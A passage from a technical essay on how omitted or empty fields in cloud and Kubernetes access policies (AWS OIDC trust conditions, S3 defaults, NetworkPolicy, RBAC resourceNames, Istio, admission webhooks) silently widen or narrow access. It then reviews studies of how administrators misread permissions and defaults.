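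There is little evidence that attackers exploited the omission. Wiz set up a decoy role with the same mistake, and nobody had abused it by the time the article appeared. Help Net Security's *Software vulnerabilities push credential abuse aside in cloud intrusions* describes an intrusion through a trust relationship between GitHub and a cloud provider. However, the attacker started with a stolen GitHub token that gave access to the victim's repositories, and a condition on the subject doesn't stop an attacker who can run jobs in the trusted repository.

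### What AWS now refuses

According to Wiz, AWS already knew about the problem in 2023 and was working on a better wizard, which now asks for GitHub details. On August 18, AWS emailed all customers with a vulnerable role. On September 6, it emailed them again, saying it would refuse new trust policies with the omission. Customers who already had such a policy could still edit it without fixing the omission until November 1, after which the requirement would apply to them too.

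The block was in place for GitHub by April 2024, when Tafani-Dereeper showed AWS's error message, although a later note in Datadog's article dates it to June 2025. According to the message, the policy must test the subject with `StringEquals`, `StringLike` or `StringEqualsIgnoreCase`, and the test must not accept every subject. All three operators return false when the key is missing. The negated and `IfExists` versions, which return true, are not on the list.

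AWS still requires a role's trust policy to test the subject in GitHub's tokens, though it has added other ways to restrict the role. In February 2026, AWS (2026) announced that trust policies could test more of the claims in those tokens. When the consultancy Classmethod then tried to create a role without a test on the subject, AWS refused.

The block doesn't cover every existing role. IAM checks a trust policy only when somebody creates or changes it, according to AWS's *Identity-provider controls for shared OIDC providers*, so an old role with the omission keeps working until somebody edits its trust policy. The block also misses conditions that are too broad but don't accept everything. For example, `repo:acme*` accepts a repository from any organisation whose name starts with "acme", including one that an attacker registers. Rezonate tested 20 organisations for this mistake and found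 it in one.

The third gap is that AWS applies the requirement only to identity providers that it recognises as shared between customers. Its list has 17 entries, including GitLab and Terraform Cloud. The list works like a denylist, since a shared provider that AWS has not yet added gets no check. Wiz's *Avoiding mistakes with AWS OIDC integration conditions* reviewed more than 20 vendors and found that the necessary condition varies. Microsoft Defender, for example, needs a condition on the session name, not the subject. The vendor env0, which is not on AWS's list, uses an audience that looks like a random string unique to each customer but is the same for all of them.

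A complete and specific condition can also go out of date. If an organisation gives up its GitHub name, someone else can register it, create a repository with the same name as the original and obtain tokens with the same subject. Among the clients whose cloud accounts Skverer's company, Astrix, monitors, 14% of the GitHub names that AWS roles trusted were no longer registered. For Azure, Microsoft's cloud, the figure was 24%. These are percentages of names, not roles, and Astrix sells a product for finding such problems. BoostSecurity's *Sleeper Squats* describes a change GitHub began making in 2026, which adds permanent ID numbers to the subject so that a new owner of an old name gets a different subject.

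### Permissions that somebody wrote too broadly

The damage an attacker can do with a role depends on the role's permissions. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) measured excess permissions in serverless applications, which consist of small functions that a cloud provider runs on demand. Only 52 applications (6.6%) had policies for individual functions, the recommended way to limit each function to the permissions it needs, and even these policies often granted too many.

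In the paper's wildcard analysis, 10 of 184 applications (5.4%) had an asterisk instead of a list of actions, which covers every operation in every AWS service. The worst configuration also had an asterisk for the resources, which gave a function unrestricted access to the entire account. An attacker who took over such a function could delete databases or create administrator credentials.

A default deny offers no protection here either, because the asterisk is an explicit permission. But the asterisk is visible in the policy, and a program can easily search for it. A missing condition is harder to find, because many allow statements work properly without one. The program needs rules that specify which statements require a condition and which key each condition should test.

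### A second default for storage buckets

AWS addressed overly broad permissions in Amazon S3, its file storage service, by adding another default. S3 keeps files in containers called buckets, which have always been private unless the owner grants access, according to AWS (2022). An owner could still make a bucket public by mistake, so in 2018 AWS introduced Block Public Access, a setting that prevents this. In 2021 it added an option to disable access control lists, an older way to share files.

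Both protections became the default for buckets that customers created in AWS's web console, but not for those they created from the command line or with code. AWS extended the defaults to all new buckets from April 2023 (*Advanced Notice*, 2022), and the change had reached every AWS region by April 27 (*Heads-Up*). An owner who wants a public bucket now has to turn off the block as well as grant access, so a single mistake no longer makes a new bucket public.

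It is unclear how many leaks the change has prevented. New buckets created in the web console already had both protections, and AWS did not alter existing buckets, just as the Check Point rule sets kept their old settings after an upgrade. A count of all public buckets would understate the effect of the new default because it would include buckets the change did not affect. A better test would compare buckets that customers created with code shortly before and shortly after April 2023.

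## Kubernetes: one configuration format, several meanings of empty

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running programs on a group of computers, called a cluster. The programs run in pods, which are units of one or more containers that share a network address. Each pod belongs to a namespace, and namespaces often correspond to teams. Users describe what they want in YAML files and send these to the API server, which stores each description as an object.

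Some Kubernetes objects are access policies, and a few agent policy engines copy their layout. These policies don't treat omissions consistently. A user without any roles can do almost nothing, like an AWS user without any policies, but a pod without any network policy accepts connections from anywhere. Even within one network policy, an empty list can mean "none" in one field and "all" in a field nested inside it.

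### Pods that no network policy selects

A NetworkPolicy object controls which connections a pod may accept (ingress) and open (egress). According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a namespace without any policies allows all traffic in both directions. Once a policy selects a pod for ingress, the pod accepts only the connections that the policy allows, plus those from the machine it runs on. If several policies select the same pod, it accepts whatever any of them allows. For n policies that allow the sets of connections A₁ to Aₙ, the pod accepts:

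- everything, if n = 0
- A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ, if n ≥ 1

The first policy therefore restricts access, and each later one can only expand it. Deleting the only remaining policy lets everything in, even if that policy allowed just one source. This fails the monotonicity test in the same way as Cisco's access lists.

The documentation from Kubernetes includes a policy that fixes the problem for incoming traffic. Without its header, it comes down to three lines:

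```yaml
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
```

The empty `podSelector` selects every pod in the namespace, as would a missing one. The policy has no `ingress` list, so it allows no incoming traffic. While it exists, every pod has at least one policy selecting it, so deleting any other policy can reduce access but not increase it.

Leaving out the selector has a less predictable effect in a policy that allows some traffic, because it can block some connections and open others. Suppose a policy is meant to let the website's pods connect to the database but omits the selector. Pods that no other policy selects now refuse connections from everything except the website. Pods that another policy already selects still accept the connections they accepted before, and now accept the website's too.

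### The `ingress` list and the `from` list inside it

Suppose three pods and a computer outside the cluster try to connect to a database pod. The pods `frontend` and `batch` are in the database's namespace, and `guest` is in another. One policy selects the database for ingress, and only its `ingress` field varies. The table shows each version on one line and leaves out the machine that runs the database, which can always connect.

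| `ingress` field | Who can connect |
|---|---|
| (No policy at all) | All four |
| Absent | Nobody |
| `[]` | Nobody |
| `[{}]` | All four |
| `[{from: [{podSelector: {matchLabels: {app: frontend}}}]}]` | `frontend` |
| `[{from: [{podSelector: {}}]}]` | `frontend` and `batch` |
| `[{from: [{namespaceSelector: {}}]}]` | The three pods |
| `[{from: []}]` | All four |
| `[{ports: [{port: 5432}]}]` | All four, on TCP port 5432 |

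The `ingress` field follows the strict reading, in which absent and empty both mean none. A stray null there is harmless, because nobody can connect whether the server treats it as absent or empty. The `from` field follows the permissive reading, in which absent and empty both mean all. If an administrator deletes the `frontend` entry and leaves an empty `from` list, the number of computers that can connect rises from one to four. If the administrator deletes the whole rule instead, the number falls to zero.

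A rule allows only traffic that meets both its `from` and `ports` conditions. A missing field adds no condition, so it restricts nothing, as in a firewall rule or an AWS statement. In the Kubernetes API reference, an empty `from` list means the same as a missing one. But the entries in a `from` list are alternatives, and a source has to match at least one of them, so an empty list ought to match no source.

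The difference between `[]` and `[{}]` confuses people enough that a contributor proposed explaining it in the documentation. The proposed text in *Update the Network Policies Page* describes a list containing an empty object as matching everything and an empty list as matching nothing. It also adds a sample policy with the line `ingress: []` and a comment that removing the line works too.

Omitting a field deeper in a rule can widen or narrow the rule. A port entry without a port number covers every port of its protocol, as on the PIX firewalls. An entry without a protocol covers only TCP, so a rule that allows port 53 without naming a protocol does not allow ordinary DNS lookups, which mostly use UDP. An entry that selects namespaces but no pods covers all pods in those namespaces, while one that selects pods but no namespaces covers only pods in the policy's own namespace.

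An extra hyphen can also turn one narrow entry into two broad ones. In an example from the documentation, a single entry admits only pods labelled `role=client` in namespaces labelled `user=alice`. Adding a hyphen before the second selector splits the entry in two, and the policy then admits every pod in Alice's namespaces, plus every client pod in the local namespace. The documentation suggests running `kubectl describe` to see how Kubernetes has interpreted the policy.

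### Blocking outgoing traffic by writing nothing

The `policyTypes` field determines whether a policy affects ingress, egress or both. A policy that omits the field always affects ingress, and affects egress only if it contains egress rules. This default suits policies about incoming traffic but works badly for others.

| Fields in the policy | Incoming traffic | Outgoing traffic |
|---|---|---|
| `egress: []` | None | All |
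| `egress` with one rule | None | What the rule allows |
| `policyTypes: [Egress]`, no `egress` | All | None |
| `policyTypes: [Egress]`, `egress` with one rule | All | What the rule allows |

Suppose someone runs an AI agent in a pod and wants to stop it from reaching the internet. A policy that contains only a pod selector and `egress: []` blocks connections to the agent but leaves the agent free to connect anywhere. To block outgoing connections, the policy also needs to include `Egress` in `policyTypes`. The API reference warns about this case and about the second row, where a policy meant to limit only outgoing traffic also blocks all incoming traffic. Someone is likely to notice the blocked incoming traffic quickly, but an agent that can still reach the internet may never produce an error.

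A correct policy can also have no effect. The API server stores network policies, and a separate network plugin enforces them. If the cluster's plugin does not support network policies, the server still accepts the policy, but traffic continues as before. Even with a suitable plugin, a pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a while. A policy that denies all traffic is guaranteed to block only TCP, UDP and SCTP. Plugins differ in how they treat other protocols, such as ICMP.

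### Role-based access control

Role-based access control (RBAC) governs what people and programs may do through the API server, such as reading a stored password or deleting a pod. As its name suggests, and as Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* defines it, it regulates access by users' roles. A role contains rules, each of which grants permissions. There are no deny rules, so a user may do whatever at least one rule allows, and a request that no rule covers gets no permission from RBAC. Here is a rule that lets a program read one password:

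```yaml
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["secrets"]
  resourceNames: ["mail-password"]
  verbs: ["get"]
```

Suppose the namespace contains three secrets, `mail-password`, `db-password` and `signing-key`. The table shows how many of them the program can read if it has no other permissions.

| State of the role | Readable secrets |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0 |
| `resourceNames: ["mail-password"]` | 1 |
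| `resourceNames: ["mail-password", "db-password"]` | 2 |
| `resourceNames: []` | 3 |
| `resourceNames` absent | 3 |

Kubernetes' *PolicyRule* describes `resourceNames` as an optional "white list" that allows everything when empty. Deleting the last name therefore gives the program access to two secrets that were never on the list. RBAC passes the monotonicity test for whole rules, as AWS does for whole statements, but fails it for `resourceNames`.

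Making `resourceNames` optional makes sense, since most rules are meant to cover every object of a type, including objects that do not exist yet. But it is dangerous when a program generates the roles. Suppose a script writes one role per employee and fills `resourceNames` with the secrets that the employee owns. A new employee owns none, so the script writes an empty list, and the role grants access to every secret in the namespace.

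The other fields in the rule require an explicit wildcard. A rule that covers every type of resource needs `resources: ["*"]`, and one that covers every operation needs `verbs: ["*"]`. In `apiGroups`, the empty string names the core group of resources, which includes pods and secrets, so `[""]` and `[]` have different meanings.

### Istio: two empty policies with opposite effects

Istio is a service mesh, software that manages the traffic between a cluster's services and can check each request. Its AuthorizationPolicy objects use the same file format as Kubernetes' own policies. The following examples come from Istio's *Authorization Policy*, with the headers removed:

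```yaml
# allows nothing
spec: {}
```

```yaml
# allows everything
spec:
  rules:
  - {}
```

To see why they differ, it helps to follow the order in which Istio checks a request. Leaving aside custom checks by outside programs, it works like this:

1. If a deny policy matches the request, Istio refuses it.
2. If the service has no allow policies, Istio allows the request.
3. If an allow policy matches the request, Istio allows it.
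4. Otherwise, Istio refuses the request.

The policy with an empty `spec` counts as an allow policy, so Istio continues past step 2. Since the policy has no rules, it never matches, and every request reaches step 4. An empty rule has no conditions, so it matches every request at step 3. As with NetworkPolicy, deleting a service's last allow policy allows every request that no deny policy blocks.

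The first example is an allow policy only because `action` defaults to `ALLOW`. That default can reverse a policy. One of Istio's examples denies POST requests (the kind that usually submit data) from the `dev` namespace to every service in the `foo` namespace. If somebody deletes the line `action: DENY`, the policy allows those requests, and Istio refuses all others to those services unless another policy allows them. Users would notice that mistake, because so much would stop working. If the rule is empty, deleting the line changes the policy from denying everything to allowing everything. Istio recommends writing out the action even when it is the default.

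Requests can lack attributes too, and Istio treats this more strictly than AWS does with `StringEquals`. In an Istio deny rule, a missing attribute counts as a match. Suppose a rule denies POST requests on port 8080. Plain TCP traffic has no request method, so the rule also blocks all TCP traffic on that port. Without the port, the rule would block all TCP traffic to the service. Istio therefore advises authors to limit deny policies to a specific port.

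### How software loses an empty list

Treating an absent list as "all" and an empty list as "none" works only if every program that handles the file preserves the difference. Kubernetes is written in Go, a programming language that makes the difference easy to lose.

A Go list with no entries can be either nil, meaning it was never created, or empty. Go's standard encoder for JSON, a text format similar to YAML, writes a nil list as `null` and an empty one as `[]`. One user objected on Go's issue tracker that nil is a detail of the language and that both should be written as `[]`. If a programmer adds the tag `omitempty` to a field, the encoder leaves the field out in both cases, and a program that reads the result gets nil.

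Kubeadm, a tool that sets up Kubernetes clusters, can give a machine taints, which are marks that keep ordinary pods off it. If the `Taints` field is absent, kubeadm adds a default taint to the machines that control the cluster, and if the field is an empty list, it adds none. *Not possible to represent absence of Taints when marshalling kubeadm configuration*, a bug report by dlipovetsky, describes a Go program that set the field to an empty list and wrote the configuration to a file. The field was missing from the file, so kubeadm added the default taint.

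That default was the restrictive one, so losing the list kept pods off a machine where the user wanted them. In an allowlist where a missing list allows every tool and an empty list allows none, the same tag would turn "no tools" into "all tools". NetworkPolicy and RBAC avoid the problem by giving absent and empty lists the same meaning. Dropping an empty `resourceNames` list from an RBAC rule changes nothing, because the rule already covered every object.

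An unset field can also turn into an empty one. *KEP-1929*, a Kubernetes proposal about default values, explains that an unset group of fields can be encoded as `{}`, even with the `omitempty` tag, unless the programmer stores it through a pointer. An unset number or true/false value can likewise become indistinguishable from an explicit zero or false, and the server then replaces either one with the default. Kubernetes had this problem in the settings that divide the API server's capacity among types of request. According to Kubernetes' *Deprecated API Migration Guide*, in the final version of that API a share defaults to 30 only when unspecified, and an explicit 0 stays 0. In earlier versions, an administrator who wrote 0 could therefore get 30.

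Under Kubernetes' conventions for API designers, a programmer should use a pointer to a list if an empty list is valid and means something different from an unset one. The pointer can be nil when the field is absent and point to an empty list when the field is `[]`. The conventions also favour storing default values explicitly, as ahmet.im, a blog about Kubernetes, notes. A reader of the stored object can then see the default without knowing which software will interpret it.

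A bug in a program can also drop a field that has a value. In *Since 1.2.0 NetworkPolicies are not rendered correctly (and not applied correctly)*, mwoudstra reported this in Kubernetes' JavaScript client, a library that sends objects to the API server. The original policy let only the controller pods in the `nginx` namespace connect to port 9000. After the client replaced the policy, the rule still had its port but no longer had a `from` field. According to the API reference, such a rule opens port 9000 to every source.

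*fix(object): properly serialize objects on create/replace/patch* (schrodit, 2025) had already proposed a correction for an earlier fault in how the client handled this field, and reviewers asked for tests before merging it in May 2025. mwoudstra suspected that the new fault was connected to the earlier one, and found it in versions 1.2.0 to 1.4.0 but not in 1.1.2. If a missing `from` field matched nobody, the fault would have cut off the controller and its users would have complained. Under the existing rule the controller keeps working, so the fault shows only in the policy itself.

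### Changing a default along with the version number

Kubernetes has reversed at least one permissive default. An admission webhook is an outside program that the API server calls before storing an object, to approve, reject or modify it. A company might use one to reject pods that run with administrator rights. The field `failurePolicy` determines what happens if the call fails. With `Ignore`, the server continues without the webhook's check, and with `Fail`, it refuses the request. If the field was omitted, it defaulted to `Ignore` in the beta version of the API, v1beta1, but it defaults to `Fail` in the stable version, v1.

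Every Kubernetes file names its API version, so the new default did not apply to a file until its owner changed that line. The v1 API became available in release 1.16, and the server stopped accepting v1beta1 in release 1.22, so owners had several releases in which to move. The migration guide lists the changed defaults. Webhooks already in the cluster kept `Ignore` because it had been stored as an explicit value.

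Kubernetes' *KEP-492* (2019), the proposal that prepared webhooks for v1, applied the same method to other defaults. Webhooks had been in testing for three releases and many people relied on them, so the proposal kept the old values in v1beta1 and set new ones for v1. The time limit for a call fell from 30 seconds to 10 because slow webhooks hurt performance. A call that exceeds the limit counts as a failure, so `failurePolicy` determines the outcome. With both new defaults, a webhook that takes 15 seconds to answer blocks the request, whereas the server would have waited for the answer with the old ones.

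Another change closed a gap that an incomplete list could leave. Users can reach some resources through several API versions, and if a webhook's rules named only one version, requests through the others bypassed the check. According to the proposal, administrators could keep every webhook up to date, but this was easy to forget or get wrong. In v1, the server by default also converts equivalent requests from other versions to a version the webhook registered for, then sends them to the webhook. The old default, an exact match, stayed in v1beta1 "for safety", since an existing webhook might not be designed for the extra requests.

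If a webhook fails closed, a fault in it can stop work across the cluster and even prevent its own repair. The proposal describes a webhook that runs inside the cluster and whose rules cover the objects it needs to run. Under `Fail`, the server may refuse to create the webhook's pod because the webhook is not running to approve it. To address this, the proposal introduced a field called `objectSelector`, which can exempt objects by their labels. If this field is missing, the webhook checks everything its other settings cover. The proposal warns against using the field for mandatory checks, because users could avoid them by labelling their own objects.

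Some products still use the permissive setting. KEDA, a tool that adjusts the number of running pods to the workload, registers its webhooks with `Ignore` so that an outage does not block anyone from creating objects. KEDA's *Admission Webhooks* guide for version 2.14 tells users to set `Fail` to make the checks mandatory. A better default in Kubernetes does not affect software that sets the field explicitly, although the setting is at least visible.

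v1 removed the defaults for two other webhook fields and made them required. One specifies whether the webhook has side effects, and the other lists the message versions it supports. An author who forgets either field gets an error when creating the webhook. This avoids having to decide which default is safer, but adds an extra line to every file. Requiring the field is probably the best choice when no default suits most users.

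Changing the meaning of an existing value is riskier than changing a default. A PodDisruptionBudget limits how many pods planned maintenance may shut down at once. In v1beta1, the selector `{}` selected no pods, but in v1 it selects every pod in the namespace. A missing selector selects none in either version. An owner who updates only the version line can therefore change which pods the budget protects. The new meaning matches NetworkPolicy, where `podSelector: {}` also selects every pod.

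### Misspelled fields and fields from the future

Before release 1.23, the API server by default dropped any field it did not recognise, including misspelled ones, and stored the rest of the object. What happened next depended on the field:

| Misspelling | Effect after the server drops the field |
|---|---|
| `ingres` for `ingress` | The policy allows no incoming traffic |
| `form` for `from` | The rule matches every source |
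| `resourceName` for `resourceNames` | The RBAC rule covers every object of the type |

Since release 1.23, whoever sends a request can choose how the server handles unknown fields. `Ignore`, the old behaviour, drops the field and accepts the object. `Warn`, the new default, does the same but returns a warning. `Strict` rejects the request and lists every unknown field. The setting also covers duplicate fields. Under `Ignore` and `Warn`, the server keeps only the last copy, as Terraform did when it discarded the subject test in the British government's AWS role. Under `Strict`, the server rejects the object.

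This repair is less complete than the change to `failurePolicy`, because the server still accepts the mistake by default. The standard command-line tool, `kubectl`, requests `Strict` unless the user changes the setting, so a person who types `form` normally gets an error. A script or other program that calls the API directly has to request `Strict` itself, or display the warnings where somebody will read them. Making `Strict` the server's default would probably have broken programs that had been sending unknown fields for years without visible problems.

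An unknown field may also be correct but too new for the software that reads it. Istio's `targetRefs` field limits an authorization policy to particular resources, such as one gateway. Versions before 1.22 may not recognise the field and can apply the policy to the whole namespace instead. During an upgrade, when old and new versions run side by side, an allow policy intended for one gateway could affect every service in the namespace. Istio recommends attaching a label that restricts such a policy to version 1.22 or later.

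Kubernetes' developers planned for this problem when they designed AdminNetworkPolicy, a type of network policy for cluster administrators. Each rule identifies the other end of the connection through one of several optional fields, such as `namespaces`, `pods` or `nodes`, and later versions may add more. If none of the fields a program supports is set, the specification requires the program to assume that the rule uses an option it does not recognise, and to fail closed. By contrast, an empty entry in the `ingress` list of an ordinary network policy matches all traffic.

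## How administrators misread permissions and defaults

Kubernetes documents what an empty `from` list does, but the documentation helps only administrators who read it and remember it when they edit a policy. *Do Not Blame Users for Misconfigurations* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) describes a commercial storage system that accepted only lowercase letters in a certain name. Two documents explained the restriction, but several customers still typed capitals. In one case, finding the cause took more than 75 rounds of communication with the customer.

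Most experiments on how people read access rules are about file permissions and involve students. The evidence about working administrators comes mainly from interviews, surveys and records of real problems.

### Reading the rules and missing the result

In Windows XP, each file had a list of rules, each of which allowed or denied an action, such as reading, to a user or a group. A user's effective permissions, meaning what they could actually do, depended on all the rules that covered them, including those for their groups, and on how Windows resolved conflicts between the rules. *Expandable Grids*, a page from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, points out that an interface built around a list of rules doesn't show how the rules interact. In its example, a user called wesley appears to have no write access but gets it through a group. Windows XP could display a user's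 effective permissions, but the display was three mouse clicks away.

In 2005, Maxion and Reeder compared the Windows dialog with Salmon, a replacement they had designed to show effective permissions. People made fewer mistakes with Salmon. In *Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (2008), Reeder, Bauer and colleagues replaced the list with a grid. Users and groups run along the top and files down the side, and each cell is green or red depending on whether the user can access the file. Clicking a cell changes the permission.

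The experiment had 36 participants, all engineering undergraduates according to Endert's course slides, *Visualization* (2009). The tasks included looking up a permission, changing one and resolving a conflict between rules. *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep* (Bauer, 2009) lists the accuracy for nine kinds of task, each with a small and a large set of files. Participants were more accurate with the Grid in 13 of the 18 combinations and with the Windows dialog in three, with two ties. In the combination with the largest gap, every participant succeeded with the Grid and only 6% with Windows.

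Those results don't show that the display was responsible, because the researchers had also changed how conflicts between rules were resolved. In the Grid, the most recent rule won, whereas Windows uses a more complicated method. Bauer raises this problem in the slides, and the team ran a second experiment to separate the two effects.

### The same display with two different rules

*Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2009) reports the second experiment, which compared the Windows method with an alternative based on specificity.

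Suppose one rule allows access to a file and another denies it. In Windows, the deny rule overrides the allow rule if both are set on the file itself, even if the allow rule names one user and the deny rule covers a large group. If one rule is set on the file and the other on the folder that contains it, the file's rule overrides the folder's, regardless of whom either rule names. Under the specificity method, a rule for a user overrides one for a group, and a rule for a file overrides one for a folder. The deny rule takes precedence only when neither rule is more specific overall, for example when one is for a user and a folder and the other is for a group and a file.

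The participants were 54 students of science, engineering or mathematics who used computers daily but had never been system administrators. Each played a teaching assistant in charge of a music department's file server, which had about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. About ten minutes of training taught them that effective permissions can differ from the rules, but not how the rules combine. One group of 18 used the Grid with the specificity method, another used the Grid with the Windows method, and the third used the ordinary Windows dialog.

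Six of the 12 tasks tested the two methods. In the Charles task, for example, a graduate must keep access to certain song lyrics after joining the alumni group, which cannot read them. In the Lance task, a former head teaching assistant must lose access to everything in a folder. In the Jana task, a teaching assistant complains of being unable to edit a handout. Jana belongs to one group that may edit it and another that may not.

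A participant succeeded only if they made no unnecessary changes and the effective permissions matched the goal. The table shows how many of the 18 participants succeeded, calculated from the published rates. The third column shows which method gives the right result without further correction.

| Task | Goal | Right by default | Grid, specificity | Grid, Windows method | Windows dialog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
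| Charles | Allow | Specificity | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Kent | Deny | Windows | 9 | 16 | 14 |
| Lance | Deny | Specificity | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Adria | Allow | Windows | 11 | 15 | 7 |
| Jana | Allow | Neither | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| Pablo | Allow | Neither | 13 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | | | 76 of 108 | 45 of 108 | 36 of 108 |

The Lance task is the clearest example of a misleading rule. One rule denies Lance the whole folder, and an administrator could reasonably stop checking there. But another rule lets one of Lance's groups read the grades file inside the folder, and in Windows the file's rule takes precedence. All 18 people who used the Windows dialog failed this task. In the Jana task, many participants added a rule allowing Jana to edit the handout and assumed they had finished, although the group's deny rule still applied.

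The Grid shows people the effective policy, but it didn't prevent most of the failures, so poor visibility was probably not the only cause. Under the Windows method, participants succeeded 45 times with the Grid and 36 times without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The Grid helped in the Lance and Adria tasks but seems to have made the Jana task harder. Under the Windows method, clicking Jana's red cell created a rule that had no effect, so the cell stayed red. Participants could see that the result was wrong, but to fix it they had to change the group's rule or remove Jana from the group.

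Switching from the Windows method to specificity, while keeping the same Grid, raised the total from 45 to 76. *More than skin deep* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2011) reports that the choice of method made a statistically significant difference in five of the six tasks. The exception was Adria, where specificity gave the wrong result by default but participants could correct it with one more rule. So the first explanation, that people read the written rules and overlook the effective policy, is only partly right, because people also need a way to change the effective policy directly.

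In the Kent task, a rule that denied access to a group was supposed to override individual permissions, but under specificity the individual permissions took precedence. Nine participants, half of the total, failed the task even though the Grid displayed the result. Reeder and colleagues call this a "slight security risk" that is probably worth taking for many applications. That seems too relaxed, since a mistake in this kind of task leaves somebody with access they should have lost. However, some of the nine may have failed because they made an unnecessary change, and the researchers had no data on how often administrators face each kind of task.

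### Firewall rules whose meaning depends on their position

Firewall administrators also have to work out how rules combine, and the order of the rules matters because a firewall stops at the first match. *Firewalls*, a Karlstad University article about Artem Voronkov's doctoral research, says that adding or deleting a rule is difficult because of this dependence on order.

Voronkov held semi-structured interviews with administrators about their problems with firewalls, then developed four formulas for measuring how usable a rule set is. According to Karlstad University, the scores correlated strongly with how usable administrators considered the rule sets. Such formulas might help flag confusing policies automatically, but administrators may not recognise which policies they misread. For example, someone who doesn't know that an empty Cisco list permits everything would probably find it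 very easy to read.

Karlstad University's *Towards more usable firewalls* reports that neither of two ways to display rule sets was better overall and that administrators' preferences depended on their expertise. Voronkov therefore concluded that firewalls need several displays. *System Administrators Prefer Command Line Interfaces, Don't They?* (Voronkov, Martucci and Lindskog, 2019) surveyed 300 people who work or have worked with firewalls about which interfaces they prefer and which they use. These respondents resembled the people who write real policies much more than Reeder's students did. But a survey of preferences cannot show which interface leads to fewer mistakes, so the two lines of research complement each other but answer different questions.

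### Settings that software changes or ignores

Administrators may also misunderstand defaults because the software gives no feedback. If a program replaces a missing or invalid value without a message, the policy's author has no reason to recheck the setting.

Xu and colleagues built a tool called SPEX to study how programs handle bad settings. It analyses a program's source code to find the constraints on each setting, such as a range of valid numbers, then breaks those constraints on purpose and records what happens. They ran it on a commercial storage system and six open-source servers, which had more than 2,500 settings in total. They found 743 cases in which the software reacted badly, and developers had confirmed or fixed 364 of these when the paper appeared.

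The 743 cases include crashes and hangs, so they are not a count of silent failures. But the paper's code samples show several ways in which a setting can have an effect that its author did not choose:

- OpenLDAP, a directory server, accepts values from 4 to 255 for a setting called `index_intlen`. If an administrator writes 300, the code shown changes it to 255 without a message.
- PostgreSQL, a database, uses the setting `commit_siblings` only if another setting, `fsync`, is on. Otherwise it makes no difference what the administrator writes.
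- MySQL, another database, has a minimum and a maximum length for the words in its search index. With a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 5, no word can meet both conditions, so the index leaves out every word.

An error that stops the program isn't necessarily more helpful. OpenLDAP crashed with only the message "Segmentation fault" if an administrator asked for more than 16 listener threads (parts of the program that wait for connections). The manual did not mention the limit, and at least two users reported the crash as a bug. When Xu and colleagues also reported it, a developer declined to change the code or the manual because the setting was invalid. The developers of Squid, a web proxy, immediately fixed the problems reported to them and improved the way Squid reads its configuration, which benefited more than 150 settings.

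SPEX would miss most of the omission defaults in access policies, because leaving out an optional field breaks no constraint. An empty `from` list is valid in Kubernetes, and the server handles it as the API reference describes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied 823 real misconfiguration issues and distinguished four root causes: settings that violate a constraint, unavailable resources, errors in the dependencies between components, and misunderstandings of what a setting does. A wrong guess about what an empty list does would belong to the last group.

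In a user study of SPARCLE, an editor for companies' privacy policies, the difficulties included making the default rules clear to policy authors and preventing conflicts between rules. This evidence is closer to the problem of missing fields than anything in the Grid experiments, but it doesn't show how often policy authors guessed a default wrongly, or in which direction.

The case for the second explanation is therefore plausible but indirect. The SPEX study measured how software reacts to mistakes, but not how long administrators took to notice them. A direct test would plant the same mistake in two versions of a program, one with a warning and one without, and compare how many people correct it. The wording of the warning would probably matter a lot. Customers of the storage system with the lowercase rule knew something was wrong because the system did not recognise their storage, but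 they couldn't tell which setting to change.

### Fixes that end the complaint

The third explanation is that some mistakes are less likely to be corrected than others. Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975 that people quickly notice when access is wrongly refused but may never notice when it is wrongly granted. If so, administrators will keep correcting policies that are too strict, while policies that are too permissive accumulate.

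The best field evidence is about how administrators respond when access is denied. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu et al., 2017) examined cases in which people were denied access they were supposed to have. The correct fix allows only that access, but in 38.1% of the cases, the administrators introduced a security misconfiguration.

Many of those misconfigurations came from trial and error. An administrator changes a setting, checks whether the user can get in and, if not, changes another. This check cannot distinguish a narrow fix from a broad one, because both let the user in. The paper attributes the trial and error to inadequate feedback. Of the administrators in the study, 87.0% checked the logs and only 1.6% looked at the source code, so for most of them the log message was the main clue. But many programs' access-denied messages did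 not contain enough information to identify the cause.

In one case, vsftpd, a file-transfer server, refused access because of `deny_file`, a denylist of file names. The message did not identify this setting, so the administrators guessed at several fixes, some of which created vulnerabilities. Somebody also had to remember to tighten any setting that had been loosened without solving the problem.

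Even an administrator who finds the cause may be unable to fix it without changing other permissions. In the Jana task under the Windows method, the administrator could resolve Jana's complaint by deleting the rule that denies access to Jana's group, but this may also give access to other members and to anyone who joins later. The administrator could instead resolve it by removing Jana from the group, but this may change what Jana can do with other files. With the specificity method, one rule for Jana is enough.

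*Multiview* describes a tool meant to make narrow fixes easier to find. When a program refuses a legitimate request, the tool tries changes to different parts of the configuration and looks for versions that grant as few permissions as possible. It then reports how each one would affect access across the whole system, so the administrator can see who else would get in, which trial and error doesn't show. The paper warns that people may notice an excess permission only after somebody has exploited it.

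Grey, a system at Carnegie Mellon University that let people open office doors with a smartphone, shows how much easier it is to detect missing permissions. If someone lacked permission, their phone could ask the office's owner, but they had to wait for an answer. Bauer and colleagues looked for patterns in a log of 10,911 accesses over 16 months. If most people who opened one door also opened a second, someone who used only the first might need permission for the second. At one setting, about 70% of these predictions were correct, and they covered about 55% of the missing permissions. In a simulation, acting on the predictions reduced the number of slow accesses by 44%.

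Bauer defined a misconfiguration as a permission that someone was supposed to have but had not received. The method depends on people trying to open doors, so it reveals little about the opposite mistake, giving someone too much access. That person never has to wait, and if they don't use the extra access, the log doesn't show it.

Questions on internet forums have the same bias. An analysis of forum posts, described by the Internet Society, found that authentication and access control were the most common challenge in configuring cloud services. But people usually ask for help when something doesn't work. A storage bucket that is open to everyone works for its owner, so a count of posts probably understates how often cloud permissions are too broad.

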